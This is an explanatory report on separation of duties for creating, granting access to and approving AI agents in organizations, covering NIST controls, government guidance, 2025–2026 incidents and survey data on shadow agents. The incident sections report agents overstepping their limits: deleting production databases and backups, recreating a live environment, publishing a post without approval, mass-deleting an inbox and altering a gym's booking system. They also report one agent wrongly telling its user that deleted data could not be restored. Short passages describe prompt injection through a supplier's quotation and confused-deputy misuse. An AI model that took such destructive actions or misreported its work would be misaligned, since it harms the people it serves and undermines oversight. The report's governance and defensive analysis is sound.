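# Separation of duties for new AI agents: who may create, permission and approve them inside an organization

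## Why creating an AI agent is a privileged act

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and takes actions through tools, with some independence from the person it works for. Organizations use agents to answer customers, process invoices and maintain servers, and on several platforms an employee with no programming background can make one. Whoever makes an agent adds a new actor to the organization that holds credentials, reads data and changes records. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task among people so that no one can complete it alone. Accountants developed the practice to guard money, and computer scientists adapted it to data in the 1970s and 1980s. For agents, it means that the person who builds one does not also grant its access and approve it.

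### The parts of an agent

In an invented example, a purchasing clerk at a manufacturing company builds an agent to take over her work of comparing suppliers' quotations. Its model is a large language model that the company rents from a vendor, and it interprets text and picks the next step. Its instructions are a page of plain English in which the clerk tells it to compare the quotations for each part, choose the cheapest supplier with a valid contract, and place the order if it comes to less than $5,000. Its tools are connections to other software, here the quotations mailbox, the contract archive and the finance system. Its credentials are the keys or tokens that those systems accept as proof of who is calling, and each carries certain permissions. Its trigger, the event that starts a run, is the arrival of an email.

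*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, contains much the same inventory. It singles out one item: an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The agent's credentials, rather than the clerk's instructions, determine what it can do. If its finance login also allows changes to suppliers' bank details, the agent can change them even though the clerk's instructions don't mention it.

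An agent can go beyond what anyone approved even when nobody intends harm and nothing malfunctions. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, gives the example of an agent authorized to draft replies to support tickets. To write better drafts, it pulls customers' purchase histories, cross-checks their billing and looks through complaint logs. Its credentials permit every step, but nobody agreed to any of them.

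Outsiders can also influence what an agent does. Conventional software acts on a click or a completed form, while an agent works from documents, images and forwarded email threads. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the sign-in standards body OpenID Foundation, explains that the agent has to infer from this material how much authority the user meant to hand over. Some of the clerk's material comes from suppliers. In an attack called prompt injection, a dishonest supplier can write a command into a quotation, and the model may follow it.

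### Borrowed access and an identity of its own

An agent either acts with the permissions of the person using it or gets its own through an agent identity. An agent identity is a separate account that the agent uses to sign in, and the system logs the agent's actions under that account.

Microsoft supports both in Entra, its service for managing accounts and sign-in. With borrowed access, the user signs in first, and the application passes the user's token, a temporary digital pass, to the service that runs the agent. That service exchanges the token for another that carries both the agent's identity and the user's permissions. The agent can reach only what the user can access and has agreed to share. An agent with its own access signs in without a user and works under permissions that someone has granted directly to it. Microsoft gives log monitoring and scheduled maintenance as typical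 work for such an agent, which can also send email from its own mailbox.

On borrowed access, the purchasing agent can place only the orders that the clerk could place herself. With its own identity, it runs at night and while she is on holiday, and it may keep running after she resigns. Its permissions can also exceed hers. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalog of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, warns that when any program runs with higher privileges than the people who invoke it, those people indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned to them. For example, if the agent can edit bank details and the clerk can't, she can ask the agent to change them for her.

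The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch on every machine and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Security engineers call a trusted program that someone misuses in this way a confused deputy.

Borrowed access, by contrast, can hide who acted. South observes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, so the finance system's log may show that the clerk placed an order when her agent did. South's remedy is explicit delegation, in which the agent proves what its user has delegated to it and remains identifiable as separate from the user. South also notes that one agent can alternate between acting for a user and acting independently. A reviewer therefore has to check each connection separately, since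 the agent may use the clerk's access for the mailbox and its own for the finance system.

### Five acts behind one button

When the clerk publishes her agent, she may be doing five things at once. Each has a counterpart in hiring an employee, where organizations usually assign most of them to different people.

| Act | The purchasing agent | A new employee |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | The clerk writes the instructions and picks the tools and trigger | A manager writes the job description |
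| Giving an identity | The platform creates an account for the agent | The IT department opens an account |
| Granting access | Someone allows that account into the finance system | The people who run each system admit the newcomer |
| Approving | Someone decides that the agent may spend real money | A senior manager signs off the appointment and the access |
| Switching on | The trigger goes live | The employee starts work |

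Suppose that one person in the purchasing department wrote the job description, hired a cousin, opened the cousin's account, gave it access to payments and signed the form confirming that everything was in order. An auditor would object however good the cousin might be, because nobody else had a chance to refuse.

Creating an agent and granting it permissions can be technically separate acts. In Microsoft's documented procedure for agents with their own identity, configuring the credentials, obtaining a token for the agent and granting its permissions are distinct steps, and an administrator must consent to the grant. Combining these steps behind a single button is a design choice, and an organization can often choose to keep them separate.

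A privileged function is one that an organization reserves for people with special authorization, because misuse would undermine its other controls. NIST counts "establishing system accounts" among these functions and says organizations should prevent ordinary users from performing them. It also lists creating accounts and configuring permissions among the security functions that only named people or roles should be able to access. NIST wrote this about accounts in general, but an agent identity is an account, so an employee who creates an agent with its own identity is performing a privileged function by NIST's definition, whatever their job title. The argument is weaker for an agent that only borrows its user's access. Creating one doesn't add an account with independent power, but it does add a new and less predictable route to the user's existing permissions.

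*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, an influential 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses "principal" for an entity that can receive authorizations and treats it as the unit of accountability. It uses "propagation" for cases where a principal with access to something authorizes another principal to use it. A clerk who connects an agent to the finance system propagates her own access to that system. The organization has to decide whether she may do that on her own authority.

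### Where separation of duties comes from

Separation of duties began as a way to protect money. In a well-run office, the person who approves a payment does not also record it and hold the cash, since anyone who did all three could steal and then alter the records to hide it. The rule is still standard. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, calls it segregation of duties and treats it as part of designing control activities. GAO's revised *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which applies from fiscal year 2026, puts more emphasis on preventive controls, meaning those that stop a bad transaction before it happens. Approving an agent before it goes live is a preventive control, unlike reading its logs a month later.

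Saltzer and Schroeder brought a close relative of separation of duties into computing. One of their eight design principles, separation of privilege, holds that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, an observation they credit to Roger Needham in 1973. An organization can keep the keys apart and make different people, programs or departments responsible for them. Then, they write, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose what the lock protects. Their examples include bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. They also caution that their principles work best as warnings and are not absolute rules.

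In 1987 David Clark, of MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, connected the accountants' rule more directly with computer security. Military security policy had concentrated on who may read secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about integrity, which means keeping records correct and preventing improper changes. In their model, people can change important data only through approved programs, and the organization divides these programs among its staff so that no one person can complete a whole transaction.

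Clark and Wilson used a purchase as their example. One person authorizes the order, others record the arrival of the goods and the invoice, and another authorizes payment. An employee who could do all of this could order from a company that does not exist and pay it for nothing. One of the model's several formal rules also barred anyone who certifies a program from running it, which is the closest precedent for the rule that builders should not approve their own agents. In October of the year the paper was published, computer security bodies held a three-day workshop in response, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

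The modern reference point is control AC-5 in SP 800-53, which requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define people's access so that the systems support the separation. The second requirement matters a good deal for agents, because a policy against the clerk approving her own agent does not satisfy it if the platform still gives her an approve button. NIST adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit function, because they could then grant a permission and erase the record of it. The Missouri Office of Administration, in a rule derived from SP 800-53, lists development, testing, administration, security and provisioning (setting up accounts and access) as work for different people. NIST includes AC-5 in its baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, but not in the one for low-impact systems.

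The two-person rule is a form of separation of duties in which one step needs the consent of two authorized people. The catalog has a separate entry for it, *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which myctrl.tools reproduces. For the purchasing agent, an organization could divide the steps by having the clerk build it, a finance administrator grant it access and a manager from another department approve it. The organization could also apply the two-person rule to the granting step by requiring two finance administrators to confirm any permission to pay suppliers.

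NIST has not yet adapted these controls for agents, so for now organizations have to do it themselves. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a NIST project to adapt the catalog to AI, whose name follows a September 2026 executive order, still had single-agent and multi-agent systems among its proposed use cases in October 2026.

### What a second person can and cannot catch

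Suppose the clerk mistakenly requests full access to the finance system because it is the first option on the list. A finance administrator who has to grant the request can ask why an agent that places orders needs to edit bank details. If the clerk is dishonest and wants the agent to buy from a company that her brother owns, she has to deceive or recruit someone else. If a thief has stolen her password, the division limits what the thief can do with it. An account that can perform all five acts would let the thief create an agent with its own credentials, and that agent may keep working after the company discovers the theft and resets the clerk's password.

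Separation of duties fails if the people involved collude. NIST says only that AC-5 helps reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", and for dual authorization it suggests rotating the people who hold the duty to make collusion less likely. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when an immediate response is necessary for public safety.

With agents, the more common failure is probably that neither the clerk nor her approver understands what a permission covers, so the second signature adds no knowledge. Competence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because models can behave in ways that even their developers did not foresee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that security risks are difficult to assess fully before deployment.

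The agencies' procurement scenario shows another limit of requiring a second approver. An organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only once, at the start. Later an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. A second approver at the start might have reduced the agent's access, and therefore the damage, but could not have stopped the attack.

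### Dividing the people or dividing the agents

In writing about agents, "separation of duties" can also mean dividing roles among the agents in a running system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend codifying this through roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They would have several agents agree before an action of moderate stakes, and would also require a human's approval when the stakes are high. In the purchasing department, one agent might read quotations without being able to order anything, while another places orders without opening the mailbox. Malicious instructions hidden in a quotation would then have to reach the ordering agent through the reading agent before they could cost the company money.

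This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't settle who controls the agents. The clerk could build the reader and the orderer, grant their access and approve them both, and would then still hold all the power that the design appears to divide. Three people can also properly share the creation of a single agent that does everything. Separation of duties over an agent's creation concerns employees' authority, and an organization needs it however many agents the workflow contains.

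### Identity governance, shadow agents and sprawl

Most large organizations already control who gets an account through identity governance, the practice of requesting, approving, reviewing and removing accounts and access rights. It covers employees and non-human identities, which are the accounts that software uses, such as an agent identity or the key one program uses to call another.

A shadow agent is an agent in use that the organization has not registered or approved. The clerk's agent would be one if she published it without telling anyone, even if it was useful and harmless. Agent sprawl is growth in the number of agents beyond what the organization needs or can track. The two often occur together, but a company that has approved every agent can still have sprawl if it approved too many and retired none. ISACA cites a survey in which fewer than a quarter of organizations had adopted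 policies for creating or removing AI identities.

Identity governance developed around accounts that are created slowly and for a known reason. An employee's account starts with a hiring decision and should end with a resignation or dismissal. Microsoft says that even ordinary application accounts are expected to be stable over the long term and have a known owner. Organizations often create agents through automation or with a few clicks in a tool such as Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building them, and may create and destroy large numbers of them quickly. Some agents can also start sub-agents to handle part of a task, so an agent's creator may not be a person.

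## Cases in which agents escaped approval

In 2025 and 2026, several organizations had trouble with agents whose access nobody had properly checked. In some cases the organization did not know about the agent. In others the agent was an official tool whose credentials allowed more than anyone had reviewed. An agent can also keep running after its purpose has ended or the person responsible for it has left, although there is little public evidence of harm from such agents.

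### Agents that nobody had registered

In June 2025 the company Context AI released an online workspace where AI agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, signed up with a work account. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), the employee granted "Allow All" permissions, which gave Context AI's product broad access within Vercel's Google Workspace, a suite for email and documents.

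Vercel was not a Context AI customer, and nobody except the employee seems to have agreed to the connection. Context AI says that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant this kind of access without anyone else's approval. Context AI has an interest in saying this, but Vercel's bulletin doesn't contradict it.

In March 2026 an attacker broke into Context AI's servers and probably copied some users' tokens. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used one of these tokens to take over a Vercel employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. Although the agents themselves did nothing wrong, the attacker could then read settings that customers had stored with Vercel without marking them as sensitive. Such settings can include passwords and keys.

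Context AI detected the break-in to its servers but at first told only one customer. It learned of the stolen tokens in April with Vercel's help. How Vercel noticed is unclear. The security firm Trend Micro cites one customer's report that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on April 10, nine days before Vercel's announcement, but notes that it has no other source for this. Context AI closed the consumer product. Vercel told customers to replace exposed keys, introduced safer defaults for stored settings, and closed the incident on October 16. None of the product changes Vercel lists restricts which outside apps its own employees may connect, though it may have added such limits without announcing them.

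Separate permissioning would very probably have blocked this route. An administrator whose consent was required for the connection could have refused "Allow All" without knowing anything about AI, because a tool for making slides has no evident need for that much access. Vercel describes the attacker as highly sophisticated, so there may have been another way in.

OpenClaw, free, open-source software for running a personal AI agent, raises the same problem on employees' computers, because whoever installs it decides what the agent can reach. CloudOne Digital's staff notice, *Company-Wide Security Alert*, describes tools that connect to email and chat, read and write files, run commands and install extensions. An employee who sets up such an agent on a work laptop defines it, grants its access and switches it on without asking anyone.

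In the best-known case, an OpenClaw agent belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, began deleting her inbox en masse. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the agent as Yue's own installation, so the case is better evidence of how an agent can escape its user's control than of a breach at Meta. Krebs on Security also reports a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, that many users had left their agent's control page open to the internet, which let outsiders read information from the agent.

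Employers seem to have reacted more to the news about OpenClaw than to discoveries on their own machines. CloudOne Digital banned OpenClaw on all company devices and in every environment it manages. Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that government agencies and state-owned enterprises in China warned employees against installing it on office devices. Palazzolo expected a wave of "enterprise-ready" versions from Nvidia and others.

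A written separation of duties would have done little here, because an employee who installs an agent privately never asks for approval. The separation works only if the company controls which programs can run on its machines, or if its email and file systems block unrecognized agents. A ban has the same weakness, and it also has to be updated as tools change names. CloudOne Digital's notice covers OpenClaw, Moltbook, Moltbot, Clawdbot and "any related/associated tools".

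### Approved tools with more access than anyone had reviewed

Amazon's engineers use Kiro, a coding agent the company makes, on its own systems. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, let Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported the case in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* includes both that account and Amazon's reply.

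According to the newspaper, AWS's AI tool Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the engineer's permissions. Changes like Kiro's normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved could proceed without it.

Amazon denies that AI was to blame and attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon also disputes employees' account of a second outage, which they linked to another coding tool, Amazon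 Q Developer. It first said that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Neither side has explained how AWS noticed the December problem. Amazon says no customer inquired about it. After staff wrote an internal review, the company introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which are the systems customers rely on.

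The dispute is mostly about blame, since in both accounts an engineer with excessive permissions ran an agent that inherited them. Amazon also stresses, in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. But that request goes to the engineer running Kiro, so no second person has to approve the action. Approving Kiro as a product would not have prevented the outage either. Requiring a colleague to approve the change, or reviewing the role Kiro was going to use, probably would have. Neither safeguard is specific to AI, as Amazon points out.

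In the Replit case of July 2025, one person was both the builder and the only possible approver. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was spending 12 days trying out Replit, a platform on which people build software by instructing an AI agent. The agent could change both the material it was developing and the production database, which held the live data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, but the freeze was only an instruction and did not remove the agent's access. The agent deleted data from the production database.

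Lemkin noticed the deletion while using the tool and posted about it on X. The agent told him it could not restore the data, but he later found that the restoration worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better restoration and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports.

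Separate permissioning would have prevented the loss, because an agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it, whether or not it obeys instructions. Replit could build this separation into the platform without involving another person, and it would be odd to require a second approver for one man's experiment. The freeze was a rule that the system did not support, which is the defect NIST's AC-5 control is meant to prevent.

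Nine months later PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, lost its live data in a similar way, through a credential it had misunderstood. Its founder, Jer Crane, used Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on April 24, 2026 the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume contained the production data and the recent backups.

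According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent used a token it had found. PocketOS had not realized that the token allowed the deletion. The article advises caution about the details because some come from the agent's own explanation. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to the company's decision to give an agent access to production. The accounts differ on whether PocketOS gave the agent this access or left it where the agent could find it, but either way nobody had approved the agent's power to delete live data.

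Crane asked the agent for its reasons and published the story. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The Verge mentions no new rule about tokens. It says "everyone is vibe coding once again", meaning that people have gone back to letting AI write their software.

A second approver might not have prevented the damage at PocketOS, because anyone who shared Crane's understanding of the token would have approved it. The agent needed its own credentials, valid only for the staging environment, and somebody had to test what they permitted. Keeping backups where the token could not delete them would have limited the damage even if everyone had misjudged the agent.

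### Bad advice that a person carried out

Meta's March 2026 incident also involved an official tool, but the agent did not change any system. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent published its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to internal communications seen by The Information. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours sensitive company and user data was visible to employees who had no right to see it.

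The exposure set off a Sev 1 internal alert, which Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1 After Unapproved Post* describes as Meta's second-highest level. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Meta said the data did not leave the company and that it had contained the issue. Meta also said that nobody had mishandled user data. It is less clear what Meta changed afterwards.

Meta confirmed the incident but attributed the exposure to the changes that people made after reading the agent's post. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated description, attributes the exposure to a "rogue" agent's inaccurate advice and unapproved action, and omits the employee who carried out the advice.

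Requiring approval before launch would probably have changed nothing, because a forum assistant looks harmless. A permissions reviewer might have let the agent write drafts but not publish them. The more reliable safeguard is to require a second person's consent before anyone widens access to user data. Bad advice from an agent or a colleague would then have had to get past that person too.

Amazon's retail site had a comparable problem in the same month, with several serious outages in one week, including a six-hour outage during which customers could not check out. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents referred to a "trend of incidents" connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that the cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate guidance.

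Reports also conflict about Amazon's response. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that requires engineers to get two reviews before deploying changes to 335 critical systems. Both can be true if the reviews apply to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. When a person acts on AI advice, it makes sense to review the resulting change, because a reviewer can examine it without knowing where the idea came from.

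### Agents left running

If the purchasing clerk resigned and her agent kept placing orders, no one at the company would be responsible for the agent. Well-documented incidents of this kind are scarce, and the Vercel breach is the closest example. Context AI released its workspace in June 2025, and the attacker used the stolen token the following spring. Neither company has said when the employee signed up or whether the employee was still using the workspace when the token was stolen.

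Nobody had reviewed the connection at the start, but if the employee had stopped using the app, a periodic review of connected apps could have removed its access before anyone stole the token. Connections between work accounts and AI software often persist long after setup, and central security teams can hardly see them, according to SecurityBrief UK. Context AI closed the servers behind its product, but shutting down an agent's servers does not by itself cancel a token that a thief has already copied from them.

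Cases may be scarce partly because of how investigators classify them. When a thief uses an abandoned agent's key, investigators will probably record the cause as "stolen credential" and may write at most a line about why the key still worked.

### Which control was missing

The cases look different when grouped by the control that could have stopped them. Some appear in more than one group because more than one control could have worked.

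| Missing control | Cases | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| A block on employees adding agents alone | Vercel, OpenClaw | An administrator's consent before an agent connects to company systems or runs on company machines |
| A review of what the agent's credentials allow | Vercel, Kiro, PocketOS | Someone other than the builder checks the access before the agent uses it |
| A barrier between test and live systems | Replit, PocketOS | Credentials for development that do not work on live data |
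| A second person's consent to a risky change | Kiro, Meta, possibly Amazon retail | A colleague reviews the change, whether an agent or a person makes it |
| Removal of access that nobody needs any longer | Possibly Vercel | A periodic check of connected agents and apps |

None of the cases in the table arose from a problem with the agent's purpose. Writing code, making slides and answering technical questions are all reasonable jobs, and an approver who asked only about purpose would probably have approved each agent. The problems came from the agents' access, or from a change that one person could make alone. Seven cases are few, but they suggest that an organization with limited time should give more of it to granting permissions than to the business justification.

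An organization's internal approvals cannot control agents that outsiders create and run. In August 2026 ABC News reported that a customer's AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and review what they do. It also advised online services to test their software for weaknesses that agents might exploit.

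### How these cases became public

Each of these incidents became public for a reason that most failures lack. Lemkin and Crane disclosed theirs themselves. Four people talked to the Financial Times about Kiro, and someone let The Information see Meta's incident report. Vercel had to tell its customers because they needed to replace their keys. If Amazon is right that no customer asked about the December interruption, outsiders would probably never have heard of it without the Financial Times's sources.

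People have less reason to report quieter failures, such as an agent reading salary files it doesn't need or slightly overpaying one supplier for a year. Harmless shadow agents are even less visible, since an employee whose unregistered agent sorts email without trouble has no incident to report. The known cases are therefore more dramatic than the typical unapproved agent, and they leave out slow losses that no one has traced to an agent.

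Collections of incidents have the same problem. The Kiro record in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, relies on press articles, a blog post and Amazon's rebuttal, so the database can hold little about incidents that never reached the press. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in this count because it sells protection against such damage. The count also can't give a failure rate without the number of agents that ran without trouble.

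The sample also leans toward software development. Engineers were using the agents at AWS and Meta, and Lemkin and Crane were building software with theirs. A deleted database or an outage is hard to overlook, and software developers often discuss their accidents in public. An agent built by a purchasing or payroll clerk could go wrong for months before anyone noticed, and the clerk's employer would have little reason to disclose it.

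## Finding and registering the agents already in use

An organization can divide duties only over agents it knows about, so it needs an agent register that lists each agent's owner, purpose, permissions and approval. No single system is likely to contain all the agents. The purchasing clerk's agent might leave an account in the company directory, a login record in the finance system and a monthly charge on her company card, and somebody has to recognize that all three belong to the same agent.

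### Where to look

The easiest place to start is the identity directory, the organization's central list of accounts. It shows every agent that has its own identity there, usually with its permissions and creation date. It doesn't reveal agents that sign in as someone else, because they look like old service accounts or employees. Such agents are common. In a survey of 228 IT and security professionals reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 43% said their organization's agents used shared accounts and 31% said agents used an employee's identity (respondents could give several answers).

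The platforms where employees build agents fill part of this gap. A platform's administrator can usually list the agents built there, with their builders and connections, even if the agents borrow their users' access. But that list omits agents built elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, asked 418 IT and security professionals where shadow agents had turned up. The most common answers were internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and platforms for large language models (47%), followed by developers' own workflows and the automation features of ordinary business software (40% each). A company that checks only its official agent builder will overlook several of these places.

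App consents reveal agents that run outside the organization's own systems. When an employee gives an outside product access to her work email or files, the email system records the grant. A list of these grants would have shown Vercel that an employee had given Context AI's product "Allow All" access. The list doesn't distinguish agents from other products, such as calendar widgets, and it omits anything the employee connected to a private account. It can also contain thousands of entries. The security company Reco recommends starting with products whose grants show 60 or more days of activity, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*.

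Checking API keys, the long passwords that programs use to call one another, reveals agents that have no account and no consent screen. The company can list the keys its own systems have issued and those under its contracts with AI vendors, then look for recent use. However, a key does not identify who is using it, and several agents may share one. A company can also misjudge what a key permits, as PocketOS did.

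Endpoints, meaning laptops, desktops and servers, are harder to search. A software inventory lists installed products, but a home-made agent can be a script of a few dozen lines that nobody installed. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared the traces two agents left on the same Windows computer. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left all six kinds of evidence they looked for, including installation records, configuration folders and a history. The other, a home-made script, left only a connection to an AI service and a command window it had opened.

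Those two traces are weak evidence unless they occur together. Even then, they can mislead, because many ordinary programs hold a connection open while they run commands. For any agent, one can also write what Canale and Soulis call a behavioral twin, the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. Their free tool, Agent Detector, therefore also checks whether the service is on a list of known AI services. They tested it five times on one workstation with 12 imitation agents and 9 harmless workloads. Agent Detector found every agent in most runs and flagged none of the twins, while two simpler rules based only on behavior flagged every twin.

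The test was small, and the tool's makers ran it themselves. They report that the tool missed, among other agents, those that ran only briefly and those inside a Linux environment on the same machine. A single scan had about a one-in-three chance of catching an agent that worked on and off. If hourly scans were independent, eight of them would catch such an agent about 96% of the time. But they may not be independent, and an agent that runs for ten seconds at the same minute every day could escape them all.

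Network traffic shows which AI services the company's computers contact. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps compares traffic with a catalog of more than 31,000 applications, so it cannot discover one that isn't listed. Canale and Soulis point out that network monitoring can't distinguish an approved application from an unapproved script if both call the same AI provider. Network monitoring also misses laptops working outside the corporate network and models that run entirely on a laptop. If an agent runs in a vendor's cloud, network and endpoint monitoring may show only the user's browser visiting a website.

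Expense records attach a name and a date to a subscription without any technical search. They show that someone paid for AI software, but not that the person built an agent with it. They also omit free products, which is a serious gap. In a 2025 global survey cited by Canale and Soulis, 70% of employees who used AI for work relied on free public tools, compared with 42% who relied on tools from their employer.

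### Estimating the agents that nobody has found

Comparing how much two of these lists overlap gives a rough estimate of how many agents are on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose the company's building platforms yield 120 agents and its app consents yield 90, with 60 agents on both lists. The company has then seen 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents. The consent list contains 60 of the 120 agents on the platform list, or half. If it also contains half of all the company's agents, its 90 entries imply a total of 180:

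total ≈ (first list × second list) / overlap = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180

About 30 agents would therefore still be missing. Chance alone could move the estimated total by roughly 20 in either direction, but the larger errors come from assuming that an agent on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other.

Discovery methods often break that assumption by finding the same conspicuous agents. This enlarges the overlap and lowers the estimate, because the formula divides by the overlap. With 80 agents on both lists instead of 60, the formula gives 135. In the extreme case, neither method can detect some of the agents at all. If the company also has 100 such agents, all home-made scripts, the three figures remain 120, 90 and 60 and the formula still gives 180, but the company has 280 agents.

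The estimate can also be too high. If one method mostly finds agents in the cloud and the other mostly finds agents on laptops, the overlap will be small even if few agents are hidden. Poor matching also reduces the overlap. If ten agents appear under different names on the two lists and nobody notices, the overlap drops to 50 and the estimate rises to 216. The calculation is still worth doing because a large gap is a good reason to keep searching, though a small one is only weak evidence that the search is complete.

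### What the surveys and scans of 2026 counted

Published figures on agent sprawl and shadow agents differ mainly because they count different things. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of respondents said their organization had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and half of those had done so more than once. The press release's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents", but those agents are no longer unknown. A company that searches diligently will also report more discoveries than one that never looks. More telling, 68% of the same respondents expressed high confidence in their visibility.

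In April 2026, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 1,000 IT, data and security decision-makers for the data company Veeam. They worked at organizations with at least 500 employees in Britain, Germany, France, the Middle East and Africa. According to Veeam's announcement, *EMEA Organizations Facing a ‘Shadow Agent’ Crisis*, 67% reported that employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT "cannot fully track", and 70% that such workflows handled sensitive data without full oversight. The announcement paraphrases the survey questions instead of printing them. An IT department that knew of every workflow but lacked complete logs for one could honestly say it cannot "fully" track them. Both percentages are shares of organizations, so they don't show how many agents are in use.

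Reco's widely repeated figure that four in five AI tools operate without IT oversight is based on anonymized usage data from 62 large enterprises, according to Lagonsin's *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (2026). "Oversight" here means approval by IT or security. The tools counted include browser extensions, as well as MCP servers, which connect agents to other software. An MCP server isn't an agent, and neither is an extension that only summarizes web pages. Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) also reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms, but it is unclear how Reco obtained that number if its usage data came from large enterprises. Neither figure shows how many of the tools can act on their own.

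Reco's count is too broad to measure shadow agents. Silverfort, an identity security company, came closer by counting agent identities in its customers' tenants, the separate areas that organizations have within Microsoft's cloud. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that a little more than half of the tenants used agent identities, and that almost half of those, or about a quarter of all the tenants, had more than 100. It doesn't give the number of tenants. The count covers only the agents that are easiest to see, since it leaves out every agent with borrowed access or a shared key, and the agents with an identity in the directory may or may not have been approved.

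Estimates of how many organizations give agents their own identity range from about a fifth to more than half:

- Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, found that 54.5% of organizations require unique identities for all agents and enforce the rule, while another 32.2% require them without consistent enforcement, as Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports.
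- Baron asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action, and 36% chose a dedicated identity. A further option, an application or workload identity, drew 52%, and an organization could choose both.
- Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite 21.9% for organizations that treat agents as independent identities. The number comes from a survey by Gravitee, a software vendor.

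These questions concern a policy, a typical practice and a general attitude, so the differences say little about whether practice is improving.

The better-known result of EMA's survey is that 65% of organizations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorized access. EMA surveyed 202 people responsible for IT or security decisions, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were using agents or considering them. TechInformed, a technology news site, breaks the figure down into 29% that reported measurable impact and 36% that caught a near miss. The agents concerned may all have been registered and approved, so the result is evidence about permissions more than about shadow agents. The Cloud Security Alliance survey also has a 65% figure, but it doesn't confirm EMA's because it covers organizations that had an agent-related incident, and every affected respondent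 reported a business impact.

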